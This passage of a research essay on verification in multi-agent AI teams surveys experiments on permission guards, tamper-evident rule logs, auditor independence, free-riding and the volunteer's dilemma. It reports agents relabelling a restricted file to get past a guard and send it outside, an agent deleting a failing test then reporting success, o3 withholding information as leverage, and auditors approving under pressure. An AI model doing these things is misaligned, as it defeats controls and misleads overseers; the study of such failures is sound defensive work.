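That calculation holds only if someone acts on the alarms. If a person spends ten minutes on each one, the alarms take nearly ten hours a week, most of it spent on actions that were fine. People notice the delays but not the harm that justified alarms prevent. A reviewer with a deadline soon learns that approving a flagged action is usually right. If the reviewer then approves them all, the 9 bad actions go ahead and are logged as reviewed by a person. Switching the checker off would let the same actions through without creating a misleading log. Madison had a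 related worry that an executive with an absolute veto might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

A second checker can reduce false alarms by reviewing flagged actions. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it upholds about 8 of the 9 justified alarms and only 2 or 3 of the 50 false ones, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining alarms are justified. However, one more bad action gets through. Using two copies of the same model would help less, because they would tend to raise the same false alarms. Letting the agent try a different route without waiting for a person would also make false alarms less disruptive.

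### Guards that trace a permission to its origin

In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) tested this kind of block on a problem much like that of the laboratory's file. An organisation called Alpha owns a restricted file, and a planning agent has to get a specialist to work on it. One specialist belongs to Alpha and another to an outside organisation, Beta. The agent may send the file to Beta only if it obtains approval, or if the file's terms allow a sanitised version to leave and the agent sanitises it first.

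Sending the file to Beta always earned the agent 10 points, and getting approval first earned 9. Staying inside Alpha, which was permitted, earned 10, 8, 5 or 2, so approval remained a good legitimate choice even when the internal route earned little. Six subject areas, four reward levels and four types of situation gave 96 scenarios. Four models ran each scenario once under each of six rule systems, giving 384 episodes per system.

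| Rule system | Episodes with a violation | Episodes finished without one |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 46 | 332 |
| Short rule in the prompt | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed rule in the prompt | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed rule and original permission in the prompt | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that reads the file's current permission | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that traces the original permission | 0 | 367 |

In the first system, there were no violations when the reward for the internal route was 10, but violations occurred in 21 per cent of episodes when the reward was 2. Those agents had no rule against sending the file out, so the 46 violations indicate how tempting the outside route was, not how often agents disobey.

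All 22 violations under the first guard occurred where an ordinary step, such as relabelling the file, could change its current permission from "restricted" to "allowed" without Alpha's agreement. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of them and Mistral Small 4 the other four. In one episode, DeepSeek's model identified that the policy blocked the better-paid route, relabelled the file and then sent it to Beta. Its instructions did not tell it to look for a loophole, but they did reveal that the guard read the current permission. In a further test on the hardest cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got past this guard in 25 per cent of episodes, so the problem is not confined to the cheapest models.

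The battery team would have the same weakness if its guard relied on a label inside the laboratory's file, because a drafting agent could save a copy without the label. A guard that traces the copy back to the original file, and the original to the laboratory's terms, would still block the transfer. It would allow the transfer if the laboratory gave permission.

The two zeros in the table have different causes. With the detailed prompt, agents never proposed a forbidden action. With the tracing guard, they proposed forbidden actions in 51 episodes, about as often as they committed them when there was no restriction, and the guard blocked every attempt. The guard's zero is close to guaranteed, because the guard blocks exactly what the experiment counts as a violation. The 51 blocked episodes are more informative because they show that the guard prevented harm without making the agents' proposals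 any safer, so a fault in the permission record could have let many of those actions through. With the prompt alone, nothing blocks a forbidden action if the model ignores the prompt. A team could use both, but the experiment did not test that combination.

After a block, the agent kept control and could choose another action. In 44 of the 51 episodes it finished the task by a permitted route, and in the other 7 it did not finish. The tracing guard could therefore block so many actions and still have the most tasks finished without a violation. The guard that read the current permission blocked attempts in 32 episodes, but in 8 of those the agent broke the rule later.

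The experiment is narrower than its title suggests. One planning agent makes all the choices, and an episode ends once a capable specialist receives the task, so the specialists never act. The paper is a preprint, the first from a small research programme. The detailed prompt stated that relabelling does not lift a restriction, but the weaker guard's instructions did not, so the gap between 0 and 22 does not show that prompts work better than guards. Adding the original permission to the detailed prompt was followed by more violations, which suggests that results depend unpredictably on wording. Zero violations in 384 episodes are compatible with a true rate of about 1 per cent, which would mean about a hundred violations a day in a system that made 10,000 such decisions daily.

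### Keeping a rule in force from start to finish

A rule can also weaken before any guard reads it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this "constraint drift" in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. In one of their examples, an agent summarises an instruction not to delete files outside one folder as "clean up irrelevant files". In others, permission to read a file becomes permission to edit it, or an agent deletes a failing test and then reports success.

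The paper proposes storing safety rules as data outside the agents' conversation. Each rule becomes a signed record with a version number, an expiry date, a scope and a test that software can run. An agent that wants to take a critical action, such as publishing a new battery summary, submits the action together with its permit, its evidence and a reference to the rules it worked from. The software works out what the action would read, write, delete or disclose, and then checks that

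- the agent worked from the current rules,
- its permit is valid and covers everything the action would do,
- no restricted information would go where it should not,
- the action passes the test for every active rule, and
- the evidence is sufficient.

If every check succeeds, the action goes ahead, and otherwise the software blocks it. Either way, the software adds an entry e_t to the log and updates the log's fingerprint r_t:

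r_{t+1} = H(r_t ‖ H(e_t)).

Here H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Each fingerprint depends on all the earlier ones, so anyone who kept the latest fingerprint can detect a change to an old entry.

This guarantees that any critical action that takes place has passed all these checks. The proof makes the standard cryptographic assumptions that nobody can forge a signature or find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. It also assumes that every critical action goes through the procedure, and that the test for each rule correctly judges the action's effects. The last two assumptions are much stronger in practice. For example, the effects of running a program that an agent has just written are hard to predict, unlike those of a command to delete a named file. The paper recommends sending doubtful actions to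 a person or running them in an isolated environment first, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

Li and colleagues applied a reduced version to 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a test of whether agents leak private information. Without any defence, agents leaked restricted information in 27 per cent of final answers and in internal messages in 69 per cent of runs. Filtering only the final answers lowered their leak rate to 3 per cent but left the internal rate unchanged. Checking messages and shared memory as well lowered the internal rate to 5 per cent. The strictest policy they tried on these runs let no restricted information through but also removed all the permitted information from the final answers. A more selective policy kept all the permitted information, with a leak rate below 2 per cent. Because these were recordings, no agent could respond to a block or look for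 a way round it.

One objection is that software cannot test an instruction such as "be careful with this data". The paper answers this by formalising only the rules that decide whether a critical action may proceed, and leaving the rest to written policy and human judgement. That seems sensible, but somebody still has to decide which actions are critical, and the guarantee does not cover any they leave out.

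### A record that holds when the agents change

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, changed the agents and kept the enforcement fixed. In their simulated mining settlement, a ledger checks every attempted act against the state of the world, accepts or refuses it, and adds accepted acts to a history that no inhabitant can edit. The original inhabitants were ordinary programs. The researchers shut some of them down mid-task, fed them false testimony and, in other runs, replaced them all with a language model. The ledger never accepted an invalid act and never accepted the same work twice.

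A guard can protect the record by itself, but it preserves useful work only if the agents can respond to a refusal. Inhabitants that trusted one planted falsehood made roughly 900 futile attempts per simulated week. In another test, a program with a false belief about some ore tried to move it more than 800 times in a week, because it was not designed to respond to refusals. By contrast, the planning agents in the delegation experiment usually found another route after they were blocked.

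The settlement also shows how much a record's contents can matter. After saboteurs weakened mine supports, a fixed procedure had to decide why the mine faces had collapsed. In one version, a warning did not keep the reading it replaced, so a long-standing problem looked the same as a sudden change. The procedure blamed innocent inhabitants in 44 of 107 cases. When warnings kept the earlier reading, a sudden change triggered a closer inspection, and false blame fell to 4 cases. The number of unexplained cases stayed at 28, so the improvement came from better verdicts, not more caution.

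Marsden and colleagues did not test the ledger against a capable agent trying to get around it. The language model also claimed 2,581 times to have finished a task, and every claim was true, so the ledger never had to reject a false one from it.

### Changing one rule at a time

The results of the delegation experiment are hard to attribute because moving from a prompt to a guard changed both the information and the enforcement. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) held the agents and the task fixed and varied a single rule. Three agents each hold some resources and must together contribute enough to reach a target. If they fall short, the rule determines who drops out of the game. Dropping out represents a penalty such as shutdown. Chen tested five rules in 228 combinations of resources and targets, with seven models, for 33,924 games in total.

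Changing only this rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. No rule was safest for every model. When the rule eliminated the richest agent after each failed round, groups of Gemini 3 Pro lost 9 per cent of their members, their best result, while groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 58 per cent, their worst. A team that replaces its model may therefore need to test its rules again, even if the new model is better.

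The wording of the rule also mattered. Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. The two richer agents could reach it without the third, but under a rule that eliminates the poorest, they can also give nothing and let the third agent be eliminated. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, a poorest agent dropped out 81 per cent of the time when the rule stated that the poorest would lose, and 22 per cent when the same rule applied without that sentence. Over three rounds, the rate without the sentence rose to 65 per cent as agents worked out the rule from who had dropped out. Abdullah X found a smaller effect of this kind. Some agents that needed less than 30 units of a shared resource asked for exactly 30 once they knew that was the limit. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed stopped this.

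Chen's game has no checkers and no messages between agents, so it cannot show which form of checking works best, but it does offer a better way to find out. The battery team could keep its agents, sources and budget the same and change only who chooses the reviewer, or only what the reviewer reads.

### What makes a checker independent

Running the checker as a separate agent does not make it independent. The acting agent may have started the checker, written its instructions or selected the material it reads. If both are copies of one model, they also tend to make the same mistakes. Madison's concerns about appointment and pay apply here, and a large experiment on human auditors has tested them.

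*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many highly polluting plants to submit an audit each year, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

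The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new system in which plants could not choose their auditors. Auditors were assigned to plants at random and received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeated ones.

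Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeated measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, the new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, and the plants responded by polluting less. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

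The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes support one another, because a plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if no one repeated the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor business if assignment were not random. There is some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own.

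Gujarat also shows that a checker can be ignored for raising too few alarms, not just for raising false ones. The regulator did not trust the audits, which rarely reported problems, and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow them up. According to 3ie (2019), which supported the study, the regulator's leaders approved the reforms (random assignment, fixed fees and repeated checks) in 2012 and put them in place in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* adds that software now makes the assignments across the state, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom.

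The battery team could copy much of this. Software could assign a reviewer at random and, regardless of its findings, give it enough computing budget to open every source. A second checker could then repeat a fifth of the reviews. If the reviewer had approved four wrong figures without opening their sources, there would be a 59 per cent chance that the second checker would recheck at least one of them. But an AI reviewer earns no fees and has no future customers unless someone builds these into the system, so changing its incentives may do less than it did in Gujarat.

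### When the acting agent explains itself

An AI reviewer can still pick up a false belief from the agent it reviews by reading what that agent writes. Strange Loop Canon's blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an informal 2026 test of this, using 150 cases about purchasing, access requests and disclosures about AI models. In each case the acting agent had some evidence for its decision, but not enough to satisfy the policy. An auditing model gave a first verdict in private. In most versions the acting agent then replied, and the auditor gave a final verdict.

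In one case, an agent wanted to certify a model that had passed its overall test but performed poorly for some small-business customers. The policy required the agent to disclose such a weakness or show that an approved measure dealt with it. The auditor objected at first. The agent conceded the gap but argued that it was reasonable to certify the model with a disclosure and that later testing could handle the rest. In about 12 per cent of cases, auditors changed their verdict from an objection to "compliant", sometimes with caveats, without new evidence from the agent. Reminding auditors to stay independent and rely on evidence reduced this to 4 per cent. When the acting agent could not reply, auditors did so in none of 25 cases.

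These results are only suggestive, because even if the true rate without a reply were 12 per cent, all 25 cases would come out clean by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The failures that remained after the reminder all involved disclosures about AI models, and were most common where the auditor had the raw evidence and the acting agent could read the auditor's full reasoning. The agent could see from that reasoning exactly which doubt to address. An auditor could state only what evidence is missing, although an agent with an honest case may need the full explanation to correct a misunderstanding.

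Under the rule the post suggests, an auditor that has objected that a required claim lacks support may approve only if the agent supplies evidence for that claim, or if the auditor drops the requirement and explains why. In the battery team, a reviewer that asked whether anyone had opened the laboratory test would need the page from the test, and could not accept the reply that the notes and the code agree. Strange Loop Canon concedes that the rule is very strict and gives up some of the benefit of using a language model, because sound reasoning can change a verdict without adding any facts. If the reviewer had misread the table in the test, for instance, the drafting agent would have to point that out using the same page.

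## Why checking gets left to others

Any of the ten battery agents could have opened the laboratory test and found 4.1 per cent. The agent that checked would have spent time on a source outside its own task, while all ten agents and every reader of the report would have benefited. Economists call such a benefit a public good, because people can enjoy it whether or not they helped to provide it. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) gives the example of a worker in a team of six who puts in five extra hours, bears the whole burden and receives a sixth of the benefit.

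Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to do the work that produces it. The same paper counts approving work without examining it carefully as a form of free-riding. This is hard to spot because "confirmed" looks the same whether or not the reviewer opened the source.

### The public goods game

Economists study free-riding with a game. Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, regardless of what each put in.

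If all four players contribute their 20 tokens, the pot grows from 80 to 128 and each player ends with 32. If one player keeps their tokens while the others contribute, the pot grows from 60 to 96 and each player receives 24, so the one who kept their tokens ends with 44 and the other three with 24. If nobody contributes, all four end with 20.

With N players, an endowment of e tokens and a multiplier α, a player who contributes x_i earns

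(e − x_i) + (α/N) × (x_1 + … + x_N).

In the four-player game, each token a player contributes returns 1.6/4 = 0.4 tokens to that player. A player therefore ends up with more by keeping the token, whatever the others do, even though each contribution gives the group a net gain of 0.6 tokens. In the battery team, contributing a token corresponds to spending a little time on checking, which makes the whole report more reliable.

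### The volunteer's dilemma

In the public goods game, each token contributed adds the same benefit. Checking is often different, because one careful reading of the laboratory test provides most of the benefit. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this situation in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. Each of N agents gains b if at least one of them checks, and each agent that checks loses c, which is less than b.

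An agent on its own will check, because b − c is more than nothing. In a group, each agent would rather someone else did it. Suppose they cannot agree on who, and each skips the check with the same probability q. An agent that checks gets b − c for certain. An agent that skips gets b unless the other N − 1 agents all skip too, so it can expect b(1 − q^(N−1)). If one choice paid more, every agent would take it, so in equilibrium the two must be equal:

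b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

Nobody checks if all N agents skip, which happens with probability

q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

Suppose the cost is a tenth of the benefit. With two agents, each skips the check 10 per cent of the time and both skip it 1 per cent. With ten agents, each skips it 77 per cent of the time and all ten skip it 7.7 per cent, so adding checkers has made a miss more likely.

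Ten agents make slightly more checks than two, an average of 2.3 per figure instead of 1.8, but the checks are unevenly spread by chance. In a battery report with 200 figures, ten such agents would open a source about 450 times and still leave about 15 figures unchecked.

The dilemma also has other equilibria. If everyone knows that agent 4 will check a figure, agent 4 does best by checking it and the others do best by leaving it alone. The team then opens 200 sources and misses nothing. No agent is worse off than when they all choose at random, where each can expect only b − c. Agent 4 still gets b − c, and the others get b. So the misses come from selfish agents not knowing who will act, and a rule that settles who checks can remove the misses without making anyone less selfish.

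### Whether larger groups really miss more

Experiments on people support only half of Diekmann's prediction. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that each person volunteers less often in a larger group, but that experiments typically do not find the group less likely to have a volunteer. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the earlier literature, that larger groups tend to produce too little of the public good.

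The best-known experiment on bystanders shows how each person can become less likely to help without leaving the victim less safe. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before the fit ended, 85 per cent of those who believed they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others were listening. If five people each helped independently with probability 0.31, at least one would help 84 per cent of the time, so the victim would be about as safe as with a single listener.

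Even in this milder result, the four extra checkers add cost but make the team almost no safer.

Psychologists also disagree about why people hold back. The usual explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could act instead. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) notes that some bystanders say they did not expect anyone else to step in. The bystander effect also appears where nobody needs help, such as when people can take a coupon from a limited supply. Embarrassment and imitation are rival explanations. A fall in checking among AI agents could also have several causes, and three experiments from 2025 and 2026 seem to have found different ones.

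### Agents that keep their tokens

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play the public goods game for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens per round and a multiplier of 1.6. Each round, the agents first chose whether to join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. They could not talk, but they saw an anonymous record of what everyone had done. The prompts gave the rules but no goal.

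Agents based on Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary language model from Meta, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in the experiment that inspired the design. None of the four ordinary models produced free-riders, defined as agents that contribute five tokens or fewer. Models trained to reason at length before answering did worse. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and free-rode 69 per cent of the time, and o1-preview free-rode 51 per cent of the time. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

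The researchers conclude that better reasoning can make models less cooperative, but their results for o3-mini complicate this. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. However, it also free-rode about 30 per cent of the time at high effort, compared with 7 per cent at low effort and never at medium. The researchers ran o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini only once each, and all the models are now old.

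An agent that kept its tokens also was not disobeying anyone, because no one had asked it to help the group. A battery agent told only to finish its own chapter is in a similar position.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the conflict of interest. Ten agents had tasks that each needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed who held what. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. Every agent was prompted to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate.

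The best policy is a simple one in which agents ask for everything they need, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A program that followed this policy finished about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Groups of agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of that total, while groups based on OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent.

To find out why, the researchers had software take over one side of the exchange. In one version, the software sent all the requests, so agents only had to decide whether to answer. In another, it answered every request truthfully, so agents only had to ask and submit. The table shows the tasks completed as a percentage of the ideal program's total.

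| Model | Agents do everything | Software asks | Software answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |

Agents based on o3 were nearly perfect once software answered requests for them, so they could do the task but did not share. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents answered requests well but often failed to ask for what they needed or to submit finished tasks.

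Judging by the agents' private notes, o3 seems to have treated the exchange as a market. About 39 per cent of its notes contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, while none of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 did. One o3 note described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the game had nothing to bargain for. Since an o3 agent gained nothing by withholding information, this looks more like a misapplied habit from competitive settings than self-interest in the economist's sense.

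The o3-mini result in the table is odd. These agents answered 95 per cent of requests when they did everything themselves, yet their output fell from 50 to 17 per cent when software made the requests. Automating the requests should have helped a willing group, or at least done no harm. Perhaps the agents treated many automatic requests differently from a few written by another agent. The second column probably overstates how unwilling agents are to help, at least for o3-mini. Yadav and colleagues also report that general ability did not predict performance, but they tested only eight models and could have missed a moderate relationship.

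Writing the three steps of the best policy into the prompt almost doubled the output of GPT-5-mini and raised o3's by 83 per cent. A small bonus for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output, but only to about half of the ideal.

### Deferring to auditors that do not exist

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, claim to have found an effect closer to the one in the seizure experiment. A model had to follow a chain of three facts through a noisy log to find an identification number. Every prompt opened with a wrong number as a preliminary guess. In most conditions, the prompt also told the model that one, two, three or five named AI auditors would evaluate the answer and correct any errors. These auditors did not exist. The researchers tested three models against background text from three benchmarks, in 22,500 runs.

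When the background came from software issues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right every time with no auditors, 97 per cent of the time with one, and 23 per cent of the time with two. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell less, for instance from 97 to 59 per cent on another background. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy did not change.

The prompts with one auditor and with two also differed in what they said about the auditors' views, so this result may not show agents relaxing because others are on the job. With two or more, the model read that the auditors had already agreed unanimously on the wrong number, whereas a single auditor expressed no view. In eight of the nine combinations of model and background, adding that silent auditor changed accuracy by at most 4 points. Shehata and Li conclude that the harm comes from the announced consensus, not from the presence of others. Diffusion of responsibility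 would also predict steadily worse results as auditors are added, but GPT-5.4's accuracy on the software background rose from 23 per cent with two to 37 per cent with five.

The "bystander effect" in the title is therefore mostly deference to a group. The ninth combination may be an exception, though one case in nine is too little evidence to generalise from. With multi-turn conversations as background, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98 to 25 per cent when one silent auditor was announced, and it adopted the wrong number in only 7 per cent of runs. In most of its failures it gave neither answer, as an agent might if it left the work to the auditor.

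### Telling the causes apart

Agents may leave a battery figure unchecked because they are saving their budget, because they trust one another, or because each expects another agent to check it. The unchecked figure looks the same in all three cases, but the causes should respond differently to changes in the group.

| Cause | Alone | With silent colleagues | With colleagues who agree on a wrong answer |
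|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Checks if its own gain exceeds the cost | Checks less | Still depends on cost and gain |
| Deference | Checks | Checks | Adopts their answer |
| Poor coordination | Checks | Some items get several checks and others none | Reports its own answer |

By this test, self-interest explains the results of the public goods game, at least for o1-mini, and deference explains most of the results of the auditor experiment. In the free-sharing game, Gemini 2.5 Flash coordinated poorly, and o3 refused to help, which none of the three explanations fits well.

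Groups can also get less out of each added member without any member doing less. The French engineer Max Ringelmann found over a century ago that people pulling a rope together exert less force each than they do alone. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fits a curve named after him to teams of language models:

R(N) = 1/(1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)).

Here c is a fitted constant, not the cost of a check. Curves fitted to teams of two to five agents predicted the results of larger teams with average errors of 5 to 12 per cent across three families of open models. But for mixed teams, the best fit had β = 0. The curve then equals the effective number of correlated judges divided by N. Ten nearly identical agents can therefore look like ten agents who are loafing, even if all of them work as hard as they can, because they keep finding the same errors.

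### Whether a model has any effort to save

A sceptic might object that this argument assumes a lazy worker, whereas a language model does not get tired or bored and so has no reason to leave a source unopened.

The objection is right that "loafing" is a poor description of what Shehata and Li found. When GPT-5.4 faced two auditors on the software background, it gave the right answer only 23 per cent of the time, but its written reasoning still scored 3.4 out of 5 for citing the facts that led to the right number. In many of these runs, it did much of the work and then went along with the auditors.

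The cost c in the volunteer's dilemma can be anything an agent gives up by checking, as judged by its instructions and training, and doesn't have to be a feeling. For example, checking uses tokens and time, which an operator may cap, and reading a hundred-page source fills context that the agent needs for its own chapter.

*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) measured how much checking can reduce a group's output. Four agents based on GPT-5.4 mini cooperated in a cooking game with a time limit, and in some runs one of them secretly disrupted the work. All agents were told to point out bottlenecks, and in half of the runs they were also told to identify who was causing the trouble. This extra instruction helped against the hardest kind of disruption, but it reduced output by 37.5 per cent when every agent was honest. Vigilance can therefore take away from cooking even if the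 agents have no sense of effort.

Agents might not check even if checking didn't lower their payoffs. In the free-sharing game, agents withheld help even though giving it would not have lowered their payoffs. When an agent neither gains nor loses by checking, whether it checks depends on its instructions and habits.

It remains uncertain how often agents skip a check simply because others could do it, since none of these experiments measured that directly. A researcher could give live agents a report with sources, vary how many silent colleagues share the reviewing duty, and log which sources each agent opens. Repeating the test with and without a token limit would show how much the tokens needed for checking affect the result. If ten agents with ample token budgets each opened every source, the sceptic would be right about self-interest, and the team would be duplicating work.

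### More guards at nuclear plants

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure. He argued that an extra guard might be working for the attackers, that guards might shirk because they rely on one another, and that managers might take more risks because they feel protected.

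Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows that the benefit of adding guards depends heavily on how much shirking is assumed. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack, and each added guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. If the guards succeed or fail independently, two guards stop 84 per cent of attacks, four stop 76 per cent and five stop 56 per cent. Six guards stop none, because each guard's chance has fallen to zero.

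Bunn then replaced the subtraction with multiplication, so that each added guard leaves the others 85 per cent as effective as before. In this version, five guards stop about 92 per cent of attacks, and adding more lowers the figure only slowly. If each added guard makes the others only 5 per cent less effective, the share of attacks stopped rises to almost 100 per cent and stays there for any realistic number of guards.

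No public data showed which curve was right. Bunn thought a collapse to zero was implausible because so many facilities employ large guard forces. More guards can also make new safeguards possible, such as a rule that no one handles critical equipment alone. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found support for two. In an earlier version of the simulation, faults shared between guards could make the system backfire, while shirking made it less efficient and worsened the effect of shared faults.

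Bunn proposed measuring the curve with mock attacks, but guards know when an exercise is under way and are unlikely to shirk during it. AI agents are easier to study because an operator can run the same task many times with one, two or ten checkers.

### Open-source software and many eyes

In the late 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He argued that open-source software benefits from having many potential checkers, because anyone can read the code and somebody will find each fault easy to see.

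Heartbleed, the usual counterexample, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts much of the world's web traffic. An update released in 2012 failed to check a length supplied by the other computer, which let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. The faulty code was public for two years before researchers at Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon independently found the flaw. It affected about half a million websites. Large companies depended on OpenSSL, but the project received only about 2,000 dollars a year in donations, plus some income from contract work, and had one full-time developer. This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, since thousands of firms each had reason to hope another would pay for the checking.

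Raymond denied that Heartbleed refuted his claim, and few people had indeed been looking. But the claim is then much weaker, because "enough eyeballs" has to mean enough people who read the code, and making code public does not ensure that anyone reads it. After Heartbleed, technology companies set up a shared fund to pay for work on OpenSSL and similar projects.

The case is also evidence that naming a reviewer is not enough. A member of the OpenSSL team reviewed the faulty change before accepting it and missed the error.

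The xz backdoor, found in 2024, was planted deliberately in a compression tool that most Linux systems include. One unpaid maintainer had looked after xz for years. A contributor using the name Jia Tan sent useful changes for more than two years, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the maintainer to share control. Once trusted, Jia Tan hid code in xz that could have given an attacker access to many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing database software when he noticed that remote logins took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and raised the alarm before most systems had installed the affected versions.

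Freund, an outsider, could find the backdoor because the code was open, but he found it by luck, and nobody had the job of looking. The script that activated the backdoor was also in the packaged releases but not in the public code repository, so anyone who read only the repository would have missed it. The battery team would make a similar mistake if it checked the notes and the draft but not the version it published.

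Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested the many-eyes claim with data in 2009. In a version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, they found that files edited by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a known security flaw as files edited by fewer. The extra developers may not be the cause, because important and complicated files attract more developers, give more room for mistakes and probably get more attention from people who hunt for flaws. The study also counted people who changed a file, and they may not have read the rest of it. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a file is safer simply because many people have worked on it.

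### Naming a checker, using fewer, and recording who checked

The simplest remedy is to name one checker for each item. In the model, this reduces unchecked figures in the battery report from about 15 to none and source openings from 450 to 200. It should help most when the problem is coordination.

A named checker can still skip checks. If it skips one figure in ten, 20 go unchecked, more than the ten volunteers missed. In the free-sharing game, the directory showed exactly who could help, yet o3 agents answered only 60 per cent of requests. Assigning a role in a prompt may have little effect, as Anthropic found with agents building a game. The assignment therefore needs to be enforced, for example by a guard that blocks a figure from publication until its named checker has opened the source. Getting the checker to read the source carefully is harder, and may take bonuses or planted errors.

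Using fewer checkers takes fewer resources and doesn't require assigning each item to someone. In the model, going from ten volunteers to two lowers the chance of a miss from 7.7 to 1 per cent. Having fewer checkers also reduces the harm from rules that require every checker to agree. *Viva La Vida* (2026) traces failures in a team of agents that searched for mathematical proofs to such a rule, combined with software that treated a checker's technical error as a rejection. If each checker crashes 5 per cent of the time, crashes alone would make a panel of ten reject 40 per cent of sound proofs, and a panel of two about 10 per cent.

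However, a small group loses the protection that a second independent reading gives against honest mistakes. The battery team could keep that protection by naming two readers for each important figure. If each reader independently skipped one figure in ten, only about two of the 200 figures would go unread.

A visible record of who has checked what helps agents avoid duplicating one another's work. But if they take turns and can see which sources someone has already opened, earlier agents may leave all the checking to the last one. In the volunteer's dilemma, the last agent always checks a figure that would otherwise go unchecked, and earlier agents can predict this. In practice, the last agent might have no time or budget left. Assigning each check to a specific agent avoids this problem, and the record then shows which checks are overdue.

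The record could also make deference worse. If it shows that two colleagues have confirmed 1.4 per cent, a third may go along with them, as GPT-5.4 did with its imaginary auditors. To reduce this risk, the record could show that an agent has opened page 12 of the laboratory test but hide the number it found until the other named reader has entered its own. Software should log the opening, as with provenance records.

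How much else agents should see about one another is less clear. Yadav and colleagues hid the public scoreboard, the system messages and the agents' own past notes. Output more than doubled for GPT-4.1-mini, one of the weakest models, but fell by 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, which may have used the information to coordinate. Because they hid all three at once, the result does not show which mattered. A list of overdue checks would probably give agents most of the information that helps them coordinate, without ranking them against one another.

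## Paying agents for effort and truthful reports

A log can show that a named checker opened page 12, but not that the checker read it carefully. People usually get careful work from others by paying for it, but it is hard to do this without also rewarding exaggeration, silence or empty agreement.

### Rules under which honesty pays

Rules are incentive compatible if each agent does best by reporting truthfully. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) gives a classic example, the family of auctions that began with the economist William Vickrey. Suppose three battery agents want the same run of a slow simulation, which is worth 8, 6 and 3 points to them. If the highest bidder pays its own bid, each agent will bid less than the run is worth to it. Under Vickrey's rule, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The first agent bids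 8, pays 6 and gains 2. If it bid 5, it would lose the run and that gain. If the second agent bid 9, it would win but pay 8 for a run worth 6 to it.

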